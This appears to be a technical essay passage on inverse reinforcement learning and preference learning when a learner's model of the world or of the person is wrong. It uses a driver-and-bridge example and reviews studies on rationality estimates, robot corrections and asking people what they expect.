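All three drivers prefer the road by 6 and behave identically. If the chance of collapse were 0%, the drivers in the top and bottom rows would cross the bridge and the driver in the middle row would still avoid it. The last column could contain any number X, because setting the reward for a safe crossing to X and the reward for a collapse to −120 − 9X keeps the bridge's value at −12 when the chance of collapse is 10%.

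This also explains the threshold of 0.5. Two reward functions can produce the same behavior under T_H but rank policies in nearly opposite order under T_R, so the distance between them is almost 1. The learner must infer a single reward function from this behavior, and no reward function can be much closer than 0.5 to both.

A learner also can't infer how a driver values a bridge collapse if its own model puts the probability of collapse at 0%. The reward for a collapse never enters its calculations, so any number fits the driver's behavior. The learner might infer that the driver mildly dislikes collapses, or even wants one. If an engineer then corrected the probability to 10%, the learner still wouldn't know how bad a collapse would be for the driver. It would have to infer the driver's values again from the old trips, using the corrected probability.

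In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct model of the dynamics would yield a nearly correct ranking. Their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

The theorem is a worst-case result, however, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break the guarantee. The smaller the error in the dynamics, the stranger those reward functions have to be. Suppose the driver puts the chance of collapse at 10% and the learner puts it at 9%. For the bridge to be better than the road at 9% but worse by 6 at 10%, the driver would have to gain more than 48 from every safe crossing and lose more than 550 in a collapse. If the learner's figure is 9.9%, the driver would have to gain more than 588 from a safe crossing. A designer who can rule out such reward functions regains some protection. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of reward functions for this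 reason, but warn that the set must still contain the true one.

The effect of a model error depends heavily on which restriction the designer picks. Suppose the designer correctly fixes the disutility of a minute at 1 and of a collapse at 100, so the learner has to infer only how much the driver likes the road. Each percentage point of error in the chance of collapse shifts that estimate by 1. Now suppose the designer instead correctly assumes that the driver has no special liking for either route, and the learner has to infer how bad a collapse would be. If the learner's model puts the chance of collapse at 1%, it estimates the disutility of a collapse for this driver at 1,000, and at 0.1% it estimates 10,000, although the true figure is 100. Errors about rare disasters can distort the estimate this much because the learner divides by a probability close to zero.

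### From wrong dynamics to a wrong belief about the hidden state

So far the learner could see which situation the person was in, but often it cannot. A chatbot sees what its user types, but not what the user means or already knows. The learner must estimate this hidden state from what it observes, using its model of the world, and any error in that model affects the estimate. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) examines how errors in the modeled dynamics affect the inferred reward when people give feedback by comparing pairs of recorded episodes.

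Suppose winter frost weakens the bridge in 5% of years, but the learner's model assigns this a probability of 1%. A weakened bridge is five times as likely to creak as an undamaged one. People compare two recorded trips, one across the bridge after it creaks and one by road that takes 4 minutes longer. Being on a weakened bridge lowers their utility by 48.

1. By Bayes' rule, a creak should raise the probability that the bridge is weakened from 5% to 21%. The learner's estimate rises only from 1% to 4.8%, so an error of 4 percentage points in the dynamics has become an error of 16 points in the belief.
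2. The people expect to lose 48 × 21%, or 10, by crossing. They therefore prefer the road by 6 and choose it in 99.75% of comparisons.
3. The learner also concludes that crossing must cost them 10. But it thinks that the bridge was weakened with a probability of only 4.8%, so it infers that being on a weakened bridge costs 208.

A million more comparisons would only make the learner surer of 208.

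Zolnouri and Cayci first bound the error in the belief. After t steps, its expected size is at most

[(1 − αᵗ) / (1 − α)] · B · [δ_obs + (3 − 2κ_obs)/2 · δ_dyn].

Here δ_dyn and δ_obs are the errors in the parameters of the learner's dynamics and of its model of observations, and B limits the size of the features in both models. The fraction at the front describes how errors build up over time. It depends on

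α = (1 − κ_dyn)(4 − 3κ_obs),

where κ_dyn measures how much the possible next states overlap for different current states, and κ_obs does the same for observations. Both lie between 0 and 1. If α is below 1, old errors fade faster than new ones accumulate. In the paper's example with four hidden states, κ_dyn is 0.71 and κ_obs is 0.32. This makes α 0.88, so the fraction never exceeds about 8.

The error in the inferred reward is then at most the sum of three terms, up to constants and logarithmic factors:

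1/√N + (belief error)/√ζ + √ζ.

N is the number of comparisons, and ζ is a small quantity that keeps the estimate stable when the comparisons provide little information about some features. Quadrupling N halves the first term but does not directly reduce the other two. When ζ is set as the theorem requires, those two terms together shrink only with the square root of the belief error. In synthetic experiments, the measured errors behaved as the theorem predicts.

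The bound depends on assumptions that exclude much of the bridge problem. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features. People have to judge each episode as if they had tracked the hidden state perfectly with the true dynamics, so T_H = T\* and only the learner is wrong. The learner's family of models has to contain the true dynamics, and the learner's estimate has to be close to them already. Every transition must have some chance of happening, which excludes a learner that is certain the bridge cannot collapse. Finally, α has to be below 1, which is impossible if some pair of states has no possible next state in common under the same action, as often happens on a road map. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that this condition can be too strict when outcomes are nearly deterministic.

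### Errors about the person and errors about the world

A learner's error about the world distorts the values it infers only if the error makes the learner mispredict the person. This is why the theorem about dynamics compares T_R with T_H rather than with T\*.

A learner can therefore treat an error about the world as part of its model of the person. If it keeps its own estimate of 0% for the bridge but uses 10% to predict the driver's choices, it can infer the driver's values correctly, provided it has enough other evidence to separate beliefs from values. This does not help the learner plan a route, because it still has to rely on its own map for that.

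The reverse happened in Reddy and colleagues' grid world, where standard IRL had the real dynamics but wrongly assumed that the user knew them too. A better model of the environment cannot help in such a case, because the error is in the learner's model of the user.

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* gives a tight bound on how much performance a learner can lose when its dynamics differ from those of the expert it learns from. It also shows that transferring the inferred reward to the learner's dynamics can cause problems. It proposes training the learner to cope with disturbances to its dynamics. A parameter sets how much disturbance to prepare for, and setting it too high has different effects from setting it too low. This training can make a learner more cautious, but it does not show which model of the bridge is correct.

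A learner can also compensate for its error by adjusting the rewards it infers, as the exact-fit formula allows. Its predictions then remain perfect as long as nothing changes. Skalse and Abate show that, under any of the standard behavioral models, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to yield the right policy when the dynamics or discount factor change, even if the model was correct where the learner collected its data. The guarantee holds only for changes in where people start.

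The learner exactly predicts the choices of the people who compared trips after a creak, but it puts their loss from crossing a weakened bridge at the equivalent of 208 minutes, when the true loss is 48. An engineer then inspects another bridge and tells everyone, including the learner, that it has a 5% chance of being weakened. The people expect to lose 2.4 minutes by crossing, which is less than the 4 minutes they would save. The learner puts their expected loss at 10.4 minutes and sends them the long way round, even though it agrees with them about the risk.

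Good predictions can also hide a learner's mistake about the world, even when the learner infers the right values. Suppose the driver and the learner both think a bridge is safe when it has a 10% chance of collapse. The driver crosses it every morning, as the learner predicts, and the learner correctly infers what the driver cares about. Because the predictions match the behavior, the learner has no mismatch to investigate and keeps recommending the bridge.

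## Using poor fit as a sign that the learner's model is wrong

Repeated prediction failures are a reason to investigate, but a learner may not detect them, because a Bayesian learner can assign almost all its probability to a bad explanation when the alternatives are worse.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) proposed using the rationality parameter β, which learners already use, as a warning that the learner's model may be wrong. Designers usually take a low β to mean that the person is careless, but the paper takes it to mean that the learner's hypotheses don't explain the person's behavior. The formula stays the same, but the new interpretation assumes that people are fairly good at getting what they want. If someone looks incompetent under every hypothesis, the fault probably lies in the hypotheses. In 2020 Bobu and colleagues extended the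 method from physical corrections to full demonstrations. They call β in this role "situational confidence".

### Estimating β together with the reward

The learner holds a joint belief b(θ, β), where θ is a list of weights saying how much the person cares about each feature, such as travel time. When the person takes an action a, the learner updates it to

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(a | θ, β) · b(θ, β),

where P is the noisy-rationality rule. If the most probable β is below some threshold for every θ, the learner raises a flag.

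Choices depend only on the product of β and the reward, so the value of β can't be interpreted until the designer fixes the reward's scale. Bobu and colleagues fix it by considering only weight vectors of unit length.

Suppose the driver now has three ways to get to work and, according to the learner's map, neither bridge can collapse. The learner considers only two kinds of driver.

| Route | Value to someone who cares only about time | Value to someone who cares only about money |
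|---|---|---|
| Toll bridge | −2 | −6 |
| Old free bridge | −6 | −2 |
| Road | −6 | −4 |

Both columns range from −2 to −6, so β means the same thing in each. The learner allows β to be 1 or 0 and starts by giving each of the four combinations of β and preference a probability of 25%. At β = 1, a driver who cares about time takes the toll bridge on 96.5% of mornings and the road on 1.8%, while a driver who cares about money takes the road on 11.7%. At β = 0, both drivers take each route with a probability of one third.

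| What the driver does | Probability that β = 1 | Probability that the driver cares about money | The same, with β fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toll bridge, once | 60% | 21% | 2% |
| Toll bridge, five times | 99% | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| Road, once | 17% | 56% | 87% |
| Road, five times | 0.3% | 50% | 99.99% |

The toll bridge fits one of the hypotheses and the road fits neither. After five trips by road, a learner with β fixed at 1 assigns nearly all its probability to the hypothesis that the driver is saving money, only because the other hypothesis fits even worse. The learner that estimates β returns to its initial 50%, and its estimate of β = 0 signals that neither hypothesis works. Someone who takes the road five mornings in a row is not choosing at random, so the estimate reflects how poorly the learner models the driver.

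### Experiments with a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, passing a laptop on the way. The robot's hypotheses covered three features: efficient motion, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Its model included 19 combinations of weights for these features and nine values of β, from 0.01 to 100.

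When the participants' goal was to keep the coffee away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. The most probable β was about 100 for one good demonstration but only about 1 for all 12 together, because two participants' demonstrations came too close to the laptop. When the goal was to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, the probability was spread almost evenly over the hypotheses and concentrated on the lowest values of β.

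Physical corrections need a faster method, because the robot has to respond while someone is pushing it. Bobu and colleagues estimate β from wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u\* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of directions in which a push can act, and λ sets how much people mind the effort. Suppose a simplified arm has two directions, λ = 1, and height as its only feature. If someone pushes it 1 unit down and 0.1 sideways, the wasted effort is 0.01 and β̂ is 100. If someone else pushes it 1 unit down and 3 sideways, the wasted effort is 9 and β̂ is 0.11. The second person probably wanted something the robot has no feature for, such as more room between the arm and their body.

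The robot then converts β̂ into a factor w between 0 and 1, which is higher when it probably understands the correction, and updates its weights by

new weights = old weights − α · w · (change in the features),

where α is the step size. The usual method always sets w to 1. To find out which values of β̂ to expect, the researchers collected pushes from another 12 people whom they had told what to correct. Pushes that the robot's features could explain had significantly higher values (p = 0.0017), and the rest were close to zero. The method needs these labeled examples, and the researchers had no automatic way to calibrate it.

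Another 12 people took part in the main user study, ten of them with a technical background. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. Within each pair, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. Every participant did all four tasks with both learning methods. The researchers showed participants the desired motion first, so the right answer was known.

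| | Relevant feature missing | Relevant feature present |
|---|---|---|
| Regret (gap between the actual and desired motion, measured in features) | Lower when the robot estimated β (p = 0.001) | No significant difference (p = 0.9991) |
| How far the weights wandered during learning | Less when the robot estimated β (p = 0.0025) | No significant difference (p = 0.16) |

Participants also reported less unintended learning, such as having to undo their own corrections (p = 0.0046). Their ratings of whether the robot understood them or finished the task as they wanted did not differ significantly between the methods. The study is good evidence that the method reduces unintended learning when a feature is missing, but weaker evidence that it does no harm when the model is adequate, since a study of 12 people can easily miss a small harm.

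### After the flag

When a robot that estimates β can't explain a correction, it learns less from that correction but doesn't find the missing factor. If it has no feature for the angle of a cup, it still has none after a hundred corrections to the angle. Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a robot should ideally identify what it lacks, but that a single correction contains too little information to do so.

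They suggest that a robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask for clarification, while an assistive robot might dismiss the correction and carry on. If the driver's assistant dismisses the correction, it will recommend the toll bridge again tomorrow. This protects the learner's estimate of the driver's values from a bad update, but if the bridge is unsound, it also discards the learner's only evidence of the problem.

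Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, respond to the same signal in the opposite way, by handing over control. Their system helps someone steer a robot arm by keyboard. It estimates a separate β̂ for each task it knows and gives the person a share of control equal to

min(1, 1/β̂),

using the β̂ of the most likely task. At β̂ = 4 the person has a quarter of the control, and at 1 or below they have all of it. In one test, the arm moved toward a goal that the system did not know. The probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to 1 anyway, so a system that relied on probability would have taken over completely and gone to the wrong place. The estimates of β̂ stayed low for every known goal, which left the person in charge.

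In a simulated study with 11 users, this system did about as well as standard assistance on a known task. On two unknown tasks, it required less effort (p = 0.0005) and led to smaller errors (p = 0.005) than standard assistance. It did about as well on these tasks as no assistance. Users then gave five demonstrations of each new task. The system learned a reward function from these and made pouring from a cup much easier than without help.

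So a robot can learn a goal it was missing if someone demonstrates it. But Zurek and colleagues' robot treats every unexplained input as a new goal. If the real fault were in its model of how keypresses move the arm, the robot would still ask for demonstrations and record the result as another goal.

A single β also does not show which of the known features is causing the poor fit. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses one β per feature and looks at how much each feature varies across demonstrations. Someone who is careful to keep a cup upright will hold it at nearly the same angle every time, but the cup's distance from a laptop may vary widely if they aren't paying attention to that distance. The robot names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations.

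In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, such demonstrations raised the learned reward's score by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible results. Demonstrations without this guidance lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. Much of the advantage came from knowing how to weight the new demonstrations, and the differences were no longer significant when all three conditions used the same weighting.

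*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose which pairs of motions a person should compare. In simulation, this improved the results by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%. A second study, with 12 people, also found a clear benefit, but the researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis in that study. When the robot wrongly flags a feature that people had taught well, it discards good information and does worse until their answers replace that information.

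Both papers assume that the list of features contains everything that matters. Their methods can identify weak teaching about a known feature, but not a danger that is missing from the list.

### Low confidence has several possible causes

After five trips by road, the probability that β = 1 falls to 0.3%, whether the driver likes the view, wrongly fears both bridges, or knows both are unsound.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing objective from a wrong model of human behavior. In one of their tests, they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which was already one of the robot's features. The robot scored this by adding up the distance at every moment, so the ideal motion was to move straight down to the tabletop and stay there. Most people lowered the cup gradually, as they would when carrying coffee. The robot's model treated their demonstrations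 as imprecise, and it could identify the goal clearly only by combining all 12. The fit was poor because the designers and the participants had different ideas of how to achieve the objective, not because the objective was missing.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that most methods assume a model of human behavior and a few learn one from data. The estimate from wasted effort assumes that people push with as little effort as possible. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) give a reason to doubt this. A correction may be only an acceptable recovery, better than what the robot was about to do but far from ideal. They analyzed 876 corrections from 120 people, many more people than Bobu and colleagues studied, but they used the data to infer goals and forecast interventions, not to test β.

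A user may also simply be bad at the task. Zurek and colleagues warn that an extremely noisy operator attempting a known task can look like someone attempting a new one. The robot computes β̂ using its own prediction of how a push will change its path, so an error in that prediction can lower β̂ even if the person pushed perfectly and the list of features is complete.

A modern AI model's stated confidence may not be an adequate substitute for measuring fit. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) tested whether models were more confident about the cause of a robot's failure when their input contained enough information to determine the cause. On failed grasps, Qwen always gave a confidence of 50, and Cosmos always gave 100, even when its answer was "cannot be determined". For both models, the correlation between confidence and whether the cause could be determined was slightly negative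 (−0.15 and −0.13).

### A flexible learner may never raise the flag

Poor fit can warn of a wrong model only if some behavior would fit the learner's hypotheses poorly. Suppose a designer notices the flag on the driver and adds a third hypothesis, a driver who dislikes bridges and so values the road at −2 and both bridges at −6. If all combinations start out equally likely, the probability that β = 1 after five trips by road is now 98.5% instead of 0.3%. The flag is gone, but nobody has inspected the bridges. If they are unsound, the designer has removed the warning by treating an error in the map as the driver's preference.

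The robot arm made a similar mistake, though no designer caused it. When Bobu and colleagues changed the starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was protecting the laptop. Other participants took a shorter path past the laptop, and β stayed low for one of their demonstrations. Whether the robot detected that it was missing a feature therefore depended on how people happened to move.

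Bobu and colleagues consider this a fundamental problem with expressive sets of hypotheses, and they recommend collecting more data, and more varied data, because a wrong hypothesis may explain one demonstration but is unlikely to explain many different ones. This is good advice for a robot with three features, but if a learner can assign any reward to every state and action, variety helps only if it includes environments with different dynamics.

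*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person whose behavior exactly matches a reward function close to their real one. The learner converges on the nearby function, and more demonstrations don't correct the error. Because the fit is perfect, a learner that estimated β would report full confidence.

### What patterns in the errors can show

How well a single β fits also doesn't depend on when the mismatches happen. Suppose the driver has only the original bridge and road, which the learner values at −2 and −6, and takes the road on 20 mornings out of 100. The best-fitting β is 0.35, which predicts the road 20% of the time. It fits equally well whether those 20 mornings are scattered through the year or are the 20 windy ones.

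*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant β with a function β(s) that can vary by situation. If the trips by road are scattered evenly over windy and calm mornings, the extra freedom doesn't improve the fit. If they all fall on windy mornings, the best fit is a very high β in calm weather and β = 0 in wind, and the observed record becomes about five quadrillion times more probable than under a single β. This rules out random slips and shows that the learner's model fails at the bridge in high wind.

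Slips should scatter, while a belief about wind should produce the same choice whenever the wind blows. But repetition doesn't prove that a belief is involved. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, describe someone who walks to work by route A four days in a row although route B is shorter. A noisy-rationality model with a fixed reward still predicts route B on the fifth day, because it treats each day's error as independent of the last. Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential rule to whole policies instead of separate trips:

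P(π) ∝ exp(β · J(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π can expect. Each trip by route A is then evidence that the person has a policy of taking it, so the model predicts route A again. In a cooperative cooking game, this approach predicted real players far better than noisy rationality did. It was about as accurate as a model trained to imitate people from much more data.

The walker may make the same inefficient choice every day because of muscle memory, limited mental effort or some other cause. Such a habit doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations, since the walker may have no unusual preferences, hold no false beliefs and know the map as well as the learner does.

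Patterns are even less help in deciding whether the person or the learner is mistaken. The driver who avoids the bridge in wind may know that gusts endanger it, may have an unfounded fear that they do, or may hate the noise. In all three cases the driver takes the road on the same 20 mornings, so the factor of five quadrillion supports each explanation equally.

A test based on scatter can even favor a mistaken model. Merker and colleagues treat consistent behavior as a sign that someone has taught a feature well. A driver who avoids a bridge every day shows no scatter, so a learner using this test would trust its inference that the driver dislikes bridges, whether the driver had a groundless fear or had correctly noticed a danger missing from the map.

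Knowing where the errors cluster is still useful, because an engineer can check the specific information the learner's map contains about that place. An engineer can't tell what to check from a low β for the driver as a whole, but if β is low for one bridge in high wind, the engineer can inspect that bridge in those conditions.

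## Outcomes, other people and questions as evidence about who is wrong

An inspection can settle a question that the driver's choices leave open, because its result depends on the condition of the bridge rather than on anyone's opinion of it. An observation separates two explanations only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the Bayes factor, multiplies the odds. Every trip the driver makes is equally probable under a false belief and under learner error, so its Bayes factor is 1. Outcomes, other people's behavior and the driver's answers to questions can separate some of the explanations, but no one of these sources can separate all of them.

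### What happens to people who cross

Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to the bridge being sound and to it having a 10% chance of collapse on each crossing. Other people then cross it 20 times without incident. This is certain to happen if the bridge is sound, but has a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, if it is dangerous. The probability that the bridge is dangerous, and the learner's map therefore wrong, falls from 50% to 0.12/1.12, or about 11%.

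The crossings don't show whether the driver likes the river. If the learner starts with a probability of one third each for an unusual preference, a false belief and an error by the learner, it ends with 47%, 47% and 6%.

Twenty safe crossings are strong evidence here because a 10% risk is so high. The road is the better choice when the risk is above 4%, and at exactly 4% it takes 73 safe crossings to lower the probability of danger from 50% to 5%. If a collapse lowered the value of a trip by 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.04%, and the same reduction would take about 7,400 safe crossings. Outcomes are therefore slowest to reveal the risk of rare disasters, where a wrong map can do the most harm.

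The calculation also assumes that every crossing is an equally good test. If only high wind endangers the bridge, a thousand crossings in calm weather have a Bayes factor of 1. A dataset that includes only completed trips will contain no failures, even for unsafe bridges.

A single collapse refutes a map on which the bridge never collapses, provided the learner can represent the alternative. If all its hypotheses give a collapse zero probability, Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero. A learner that can represent the alternative must still allow for false reports. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.0001 to being wrong, and false reports of a collapse occur on one crossing in a million. One report then raises that probability to 91%. If false reports occur on one crossing in a thousand, it rises only to 1%.

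The driver's caution limits this evidence, since 20 crossings would take 22 years at a rate of one every 400 mornings. If the learner decides that the driver likes the road and recommends it to others, they will stop crossing too. The driver also can't find out whether the fear is groundless by staying away. Sending people across to find out would be dangerous, because if each crossing carries a 10% risk of collapse, 20 crossings have an 88% chance of including at least one.

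Neither the user nor the preference learner should be presumed right. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argues that people trying to learn the true probabilities face the same difficulties as researchers, because both have limited data and may make wrong assumptions. Manski considers it "hopelessly optimistic" to suppose that people's expectations are generally correct, even approximately.

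A learner also has to keep track of whose beliefs an outcome should change. Twenty safe crossings are evidence about the bridge, but they affect the driver's beliefs only if the driver hears about them. Rawat and Rust point out that some IRL methods ignore this distinction. These methods work directly from recorded outcomes, without a separate model of the dynamics, and so implicitly assume that people's expectations match those records.

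### What other drivers do

Suppose most local people would notice the cracks in an unsound bridge, so each person avoids the bridge with a probability of 0.9 if it is dangerous and 0.05 if it is safe. One person avoiding it then multiplies the odds of danger by 18. Three people who independently decide to avoid it multiply the odds by 18³, or 5,832. A learner that initially gave danger a probability of 1 in 1,000 should now raise it to about 85%.

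People who cross the bridge also provide evidence about whether it is dangerous. Each person crosses with probability 0.1 if it is dangerous and 0.95 if it is safe, so one crossing lowers the odds of danger by a factor of 9.5. A learner that examines only mismatches counts the people who avoid the bridge but not those who cross it, so it will overestimate the danger.

Three people who heard the same rumor are worth little more than one. If all of them simply follow it, and the rumor is as reliable as one person's judgment, their combined Bayes factor is 18. The learner usually can't tell whether people have talked, so let ρ be the probability that they all follow one source. For n people who avoid the bridge, the Bayes factor is

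[ρ · 0.9 + (1 − ρ) · 0.9ⁿ] / [ρ · 0.05 + (1 − ρ) · 0.05ⁿ].

| Probability of a single source | Three people avoid the bridge | Ten people avoid the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,832 | 3.6 trillion |
| 1% | 1,171 | 708 |
| 10% | 146 | 81 |
| 100% | 18 | 18 |

Even a 1% chance of a common source removes most of the evidence's weight. In the middle two rows, agreement among ten people is weaker evidence than agreement among three. If ten people judge a dangerous bridge independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one will cross it anyway, so complete agreement suggests they did not judge independently.

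People can also share an error without having spoken to each other. Many expect a ball that rolls out of a curved tube to keep curving, although it travels in a straight line. Asking more people would produce more agreement on the wrong answer. The Lunar Lander players in Reddy and colleagues' experiment seem to have shared a misconception too.

A bridge's appearance can mislead people in the same way. If this bridge is sound but sways so alarmingly that 80% of people would avoid it, each person's avoidance has a Bayes factor of only 0.9/0.8, and three people avoiding it favor danger by about 1.4 to 1. The figure of 0.05 would then be badly wrong for this bridge, even if it were right for bridges on average. For a better estimate, the learner needs records of how often people have avoided sound bridges that look like this one.

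### Changing the task

A taste for the road should also affect choices where safety is not in question. Suppose the driver chooses between two roads that everyone considers safe, and the one along the river takes 5 minutes longer. A driver who values the view at 10 gains 5 by taking the river road and takes it with probability 99.3%, while a driver who only wants to avoid a collapse loses 5 and takes it with probability 0.7%. A single choice therefore gives a Bayes factor of about 148, in favor of a taste for the view if the driver takes the river road and against it otherwise.

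If the learner initially gave each explanation a probability of one third and the driver takes the shorter road, the probability of an unusual preference falls to 0.3%. False belief and learner error rise to 49.8% each. They remain equally likely because the driver fears the bridge under both explanations and neither road has a bridge.

This choice tests only the preference that the designer had in mind. A driver who usually takes the road for the bakery on it, or who dislikes all bridges, would also pick the shorter road here. To test for a dislike of bridges, the designer would have to offer a bridge that the driver trusts. The theorem about two environments uses the same logic.

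Changing the task can also test a learner's whole account of a person. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which a model fitted to the control group of a field experiment accurately predicted how the treatment group's behavior would change. A correct prediction of this kind is better evidence for a model than a good fit to old data. But a failed prediction does not by itself show whether the model is wrong about people's values, their beliefs or the world.

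*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a system in which a person corrects a robot by moving virtual objects in its scene. When someone instead drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the edge of the table, follows a longer path and changes its posture, and any of these could be what the person wanted. In this system, the robot repeats the same motion while the person moves objects until the motion is acceptable. Since the motion stays the same, only the moved object can explain the edit.

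Ngui and colleagues tested this with a laptop next to a cup, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When the models learned from corrections to the robot's path, all of them penalized the area around both objects. When they learned from edits that moved the laptop, the best model learned something close to the true preference, while two others penalized too large an area and an older method never linked the penalty to the laptop. The researchers made all the corrections and edits themselves, so it is not yet clear how well ordinary users would do.

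The edits show which object a preference concerns, but they do not test the robot's dynamics. Someone who moves a laptop because they wrongly think the arm will spill coffee on it makes the same edit as someone who correctly expects a spill.

### Robots that ask for guidance

Asking people is more direct, but in the most recent experiments, robots ask only about what people value. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker and colleagues have a robot ask for new demonstrations of a feature that varied too much in the earlier ones. The robot decides how much variation is too much by using simulated demonstrators, some of whom attend to the feature while others ignore it.

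The 12 participants knew in advance that the robot should keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from the laptop and people. Telling them which feature was uncertain still improved the learned reward, largely through better weighting of the demonstrations. The reward did not improve when they received no guidance or saw the robot's own attempt.

People who had watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it needed help with. Similarly, a driver who sees a navigation app recommend the bridge can tell that the app's recommendation differs from their own choice, but not that the app has no information about cracks. In the robot study, naming the feature did not significantly change participants' workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot and two preferred no guidance.

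In *Asking Smarter Questions*, people compare two motions instead. The robot keeps what it learned about features that people taught well, discards what it inferred about the others, and picks the pair of motions whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Merker and colleagues tested this with another 12 people, who answered ten questions on each of two tasks in every condition. Discarding the unreliable inferences and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and combining them helped more (p = 0.002). Telling people what to focus on also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload (p = 0.002 for both).

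Focusing on one feature has a drawback, however. In simulations where people had taught only one feature poorly, the results with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The answers no longer contained information about how to balance that feature against the rest. One participant in the user study was similarly unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Neither study tests whether the robot is right about the world. The robot and the person see the same motions, and the robot only has to learn how much each feature matters. The robot also could not simply apply its rule for choosing questions to the bridge. The expected information from a question is the learner's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which hypothesis was true. If every hypothesis gives the same probabilities for the possible answers, the difference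 is zero. A learner that is certain the bridge is sound therefore expects to learn nothing about it by asking whether anyone has seen cracks, and will ask about preferences instead.

### Asking what the person expects

Asking which action a person prefers is especially unhelpful when the person is mistaken about what an action does. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a machine with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the safe state but has mixed up the switches, so any reward function that looks right to the supervisor will lead the machine to the unsafe state. Asking which state the supervisor wants, instead of which switch, avoids repeating the mistake.

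Their method starts with a reward function that someone has written for a robot, and assumes that the function makes sense in that person's model. Any state the person wants the robot to reach must then be part of every optimal plan in that model, and any state they want it to avoid must be part of none. The robot therefore lists the states that are in every optimal plan as candidates to reach, and those that are in none as candidates to avoid. It looks for a plan in its own model that reaches every state on the first list and avoids every state on the second. If no such plan exists, it asks whether it needs to reach or avoid the states that cause the conflict.

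In grid worlds with up to 144 squares, the method needed an average of 1.4 to 14.25 questions, depending on the task. A simplified version of an older method, which asked no questions, produced plans that violated an average of 0.9 to 6 of the person's expectations. A program answered the questions, so the experiments did not test whether real people could answer them reliably.

The method assumes that both models are known and that the robot's is correct. This works when the supervisor is confused, but it fails when the learner's model wrongly represents an unsound bridge as safe. Suppose the driver says that the car must reach work and stay out of the river. Crossing the bridge satisfies both conditions in the learner's model, so the learner recommends the bridge without asking anything further.

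It helps to ask the driver what they expect to happen as well as what they want. The table shows how an honest driver would answer under each explanation.

| Question | Unusual preference | False belief | Learner error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which route do you prefer? | The road | The road | The road |
| Which would you prefer if the bridge were certain to hold? | The road | The bridge | The bridge |
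| How likely is the bridge to collapse when you cross? | 0% | 10% | 10% |

Asking which route the driver prefers only confirms what the learner already knows from the trips. The other two questions both identify an unusual preference, but the one about the chance of collapse also shows how much of the detour the fear explains. A driver who answers 2% should value the bridge at −4, which is still better than −6 for the road. If that driver takes the road every day, fear of a collapse cannot be the only reason.

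The answer is also a claim about the bridge, so an inspection can support or refute it, but no fact about the bridge could show that a preference for the road is mistaken.

Manski gives an example in which economists drew conclusions about values without asking about expectations. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other player rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which economists have taken as evidence that they value fairness. Manski considers six types of proposer, combining two sets of values (selfish or fair-minded) with three beliefs about how likely the other player is to accept. Four of the six types offer half.

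One of these four is entirely selfish and believes that the chance of acceptance equals the share on offer. This proposer would expect an offer of one quarter to have a 25% chance of acceptance, while one of the fair-minded types that offers half would expect 75%. Asking people what they expect can therefore distinguish two who make the same choice. But under another of the three beliefs, selfish and fair-minded proposers both offer half and both expect an offer of one quarter to have a one-in-three chance, so distinguishing them would take a different game or a question about their values.

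### The limits of self-report

Surveys have asked people for probabilities since the early 1990s. In one that Manski helped design, interviewers asked 3,561 workers for the percent chance that they would lose their jobs in the next year. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.7%, so a researcher who assumed everyone had the same expectation would have been far off for many of them. Manski concludes that people mostly give sensible, consistent answers about well-defined events that matter in their lives, and whether a bridge will hold on the way to work is such an event.

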